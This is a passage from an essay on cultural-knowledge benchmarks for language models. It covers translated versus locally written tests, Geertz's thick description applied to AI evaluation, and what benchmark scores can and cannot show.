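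Other parts of the audit are weaker still. A program did most of the scoring, and two human raters agreed less often than chance would predict on two of the six criteria. The researchers also wrote 50 questions, many about oral traditions and community knowledge, which scored better on the same criteria. This shows that the criteria can be used to identify such questions, but the researchers designed the questions to score well.

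Some rites are passed on by word of mouth. If a benchmark's builders require a web page for every answer, they can't use an elder's account of the kola nut rite until somebody publishes it. CAB-Igbo avoided this problem by working from community sources, but outsiders can't easily verify its answer key.

### Whether a translated test will do

Writing local questions is slow, so developers often translate an English test instead. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined when this works. They gave 29 models machine-translated versions of MMLU, a standard English test of school and professional subjects, and tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages.

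The researchers first measured how similarly the translated and local tests ranked the models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But strong models do well on almost everything, so similar rankings prove little. They therefore predicted each model's local score from its size and its reading ability in the language, then checked whether adding the translated score improved the prediction.

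| Local test | Similarity of rankings | Does the translated score add information? |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | Yes |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | Yes |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 | Yes |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes | 0.85 | Yes |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | Marginal |
| Second set of Estonian exam questions | 0.72 | Marginal |
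| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | No |

Translation worked best where the local test covered much the same school subjects as MMLU, and worst for facts about Swedish people and events. The Swedish test was also the only one with open-ended answers, so the format may explain part of the result. The translated score still helped predict how models did on a Norwegian quiz, even though annotators judged that 75 of 100 sampled questions needed cultural or regional knowledge.

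These results show which models do better than others, but not how much any model knows about a particular culture. A model could come first of 29 on both a translated test and a test of Igbo customs and still get most of the Igbo questions wrong. None of the seven local tests focuses on food, clothing or rituals, so the case for replacing questions about those subjects with translated tests is weaker than it appears from the table.

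### Recalling facts and understanding them

Clifford Geertz's idea of thick description gives a reason to doubt that any list would be enough, even though a better one could in principle meet all the objections so far. He saw culture as "webs of significance" that people spin, as AlKhamissi and colleagues recall in their preprint, and thought studying it meant interpreting what people do. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) describes the aim as working out how a practice gives a community a larger sense of meaning and purpose.

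Geertz's best-known example is the Balinese cockfight, which *Culture in the Code* (2026) uses to criticise AI evaluation. An observer could record that two cocks fight, men bet on them and women don't take part. The betting makes little economic sense. Geertz interpreted the cockfight as a contest over status, and the men most involved were often the most respected in the community. A model could answer many questions about the birds, the stakes and the rules without showing any understanding of what the fight meant to these men.

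Benchmark builders have responded with harder formats. Guo and colleagues set their concepts in everyday situations, and *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* asks for written explanations. But a model can also recall an explanation from its training data. Geertz's essay on the Balinese cockfight is famous, so a model asked why the men bet so heavily could repeat his interpretation. It would get full marks for explaining what the betting means, though repeating that explanation takes no more interpretation than naming the bird. A question about an unfamiliar case, such as whether a man should bet against his cousin's cock and why, would be better evidence of understanding.

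Thick and thin tests also depend on each other, since nobody can interpret the cockfight without knowing who fights whom and who bets. This is a good reason to use both, as Qadri and colleagues recommend.

### The case for a list of facts

Factual questions are useful because people can check the answers. Branco and colleagues' guidelines give the example of the year Portugal abolished slavery. The right answer is 1869, and 1761 is wrong because only the trade ended that year. People can't check in the same way whether an essay on the meaning of a wedding deserves 6 or 7 out of 10. Factual answers are also easy to mark, and researchers can put the same questions to every new model and compare the results.

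The best argument for the benchmarks is that failure can be informative even when success isn't. A model that doesn't know that the honggaitou is for brides can't understand what it means when the groom lifts it off. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model that understands a custom answers a basic question about it correctly 95% of the time, and one that doesn't is still right 60% of the time, through recall or guessing. If both kinds of model are equally likely at the start, a right answer raises the probability of understanding from 50% to only 61%, while a wrong answer lowers it to 11%.

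The argument depends on clear questions and accurate marking. If a fifth of otherwise correct answers are also marked wrong because of a formatting rule or a faulty answer key, a wrong answer lowers the probability only to 32%. Several benchmarks have this problem, including CUNIT, which rejected correct rankings written in the wrong format. Before concluding that a model lacks the knowledge, researchers should reword the question, ask it in another language, and have someone from the culture check the answer key.

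### What a score supports

Suppose a model scores 80% on multiple-choice questions about Nigerian food. The table lists some conclusions a reader might draw.

| Conclusion | Does the score support it? |
|---|---|
| The model chose the reference answer to 80% of these questions, in this language and format | Yes |
| It did better on this test than a model that scored 60% under the same conditions | Yes, if there are enough questions |
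| It lacks usable knowledge of many of the dishes it got wrong | Probably, once someone has checked the questions and the key |
| It knows 80% of Nigerian food | No, because the questions aren't a random sample of Nigerian dishes |
| It knows Nigerian food better than Korean food, on which it scored 70% | Only if the two sets are equally hard |
| It can explain what the dishes mean to the people who eat them | No |
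| It will suggest these dishes when nobody mentions Nigeria | No |

The number of questions matters more than many published rankings suggest. CulturalBench averages 38 questions per region, and a score of 80% on that many questions has a margin of error of about 13 points in either direction. Such scores can show that a model knows one region far better than another if the questions are equally hard, but they can't reliably rank regions that are a few points apart.

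Showing that a model understands a cultural object would require several kinds of evidence. For the kola nut, the model would have to identify it, explain its ritual use well enough to satisfy Igbo judges, work out what should happen in a situation that no published account describes, and indicate where customs differ between communities. Each task would need a separate score, because a good average could hide complete failure on the unfamiliar situation.
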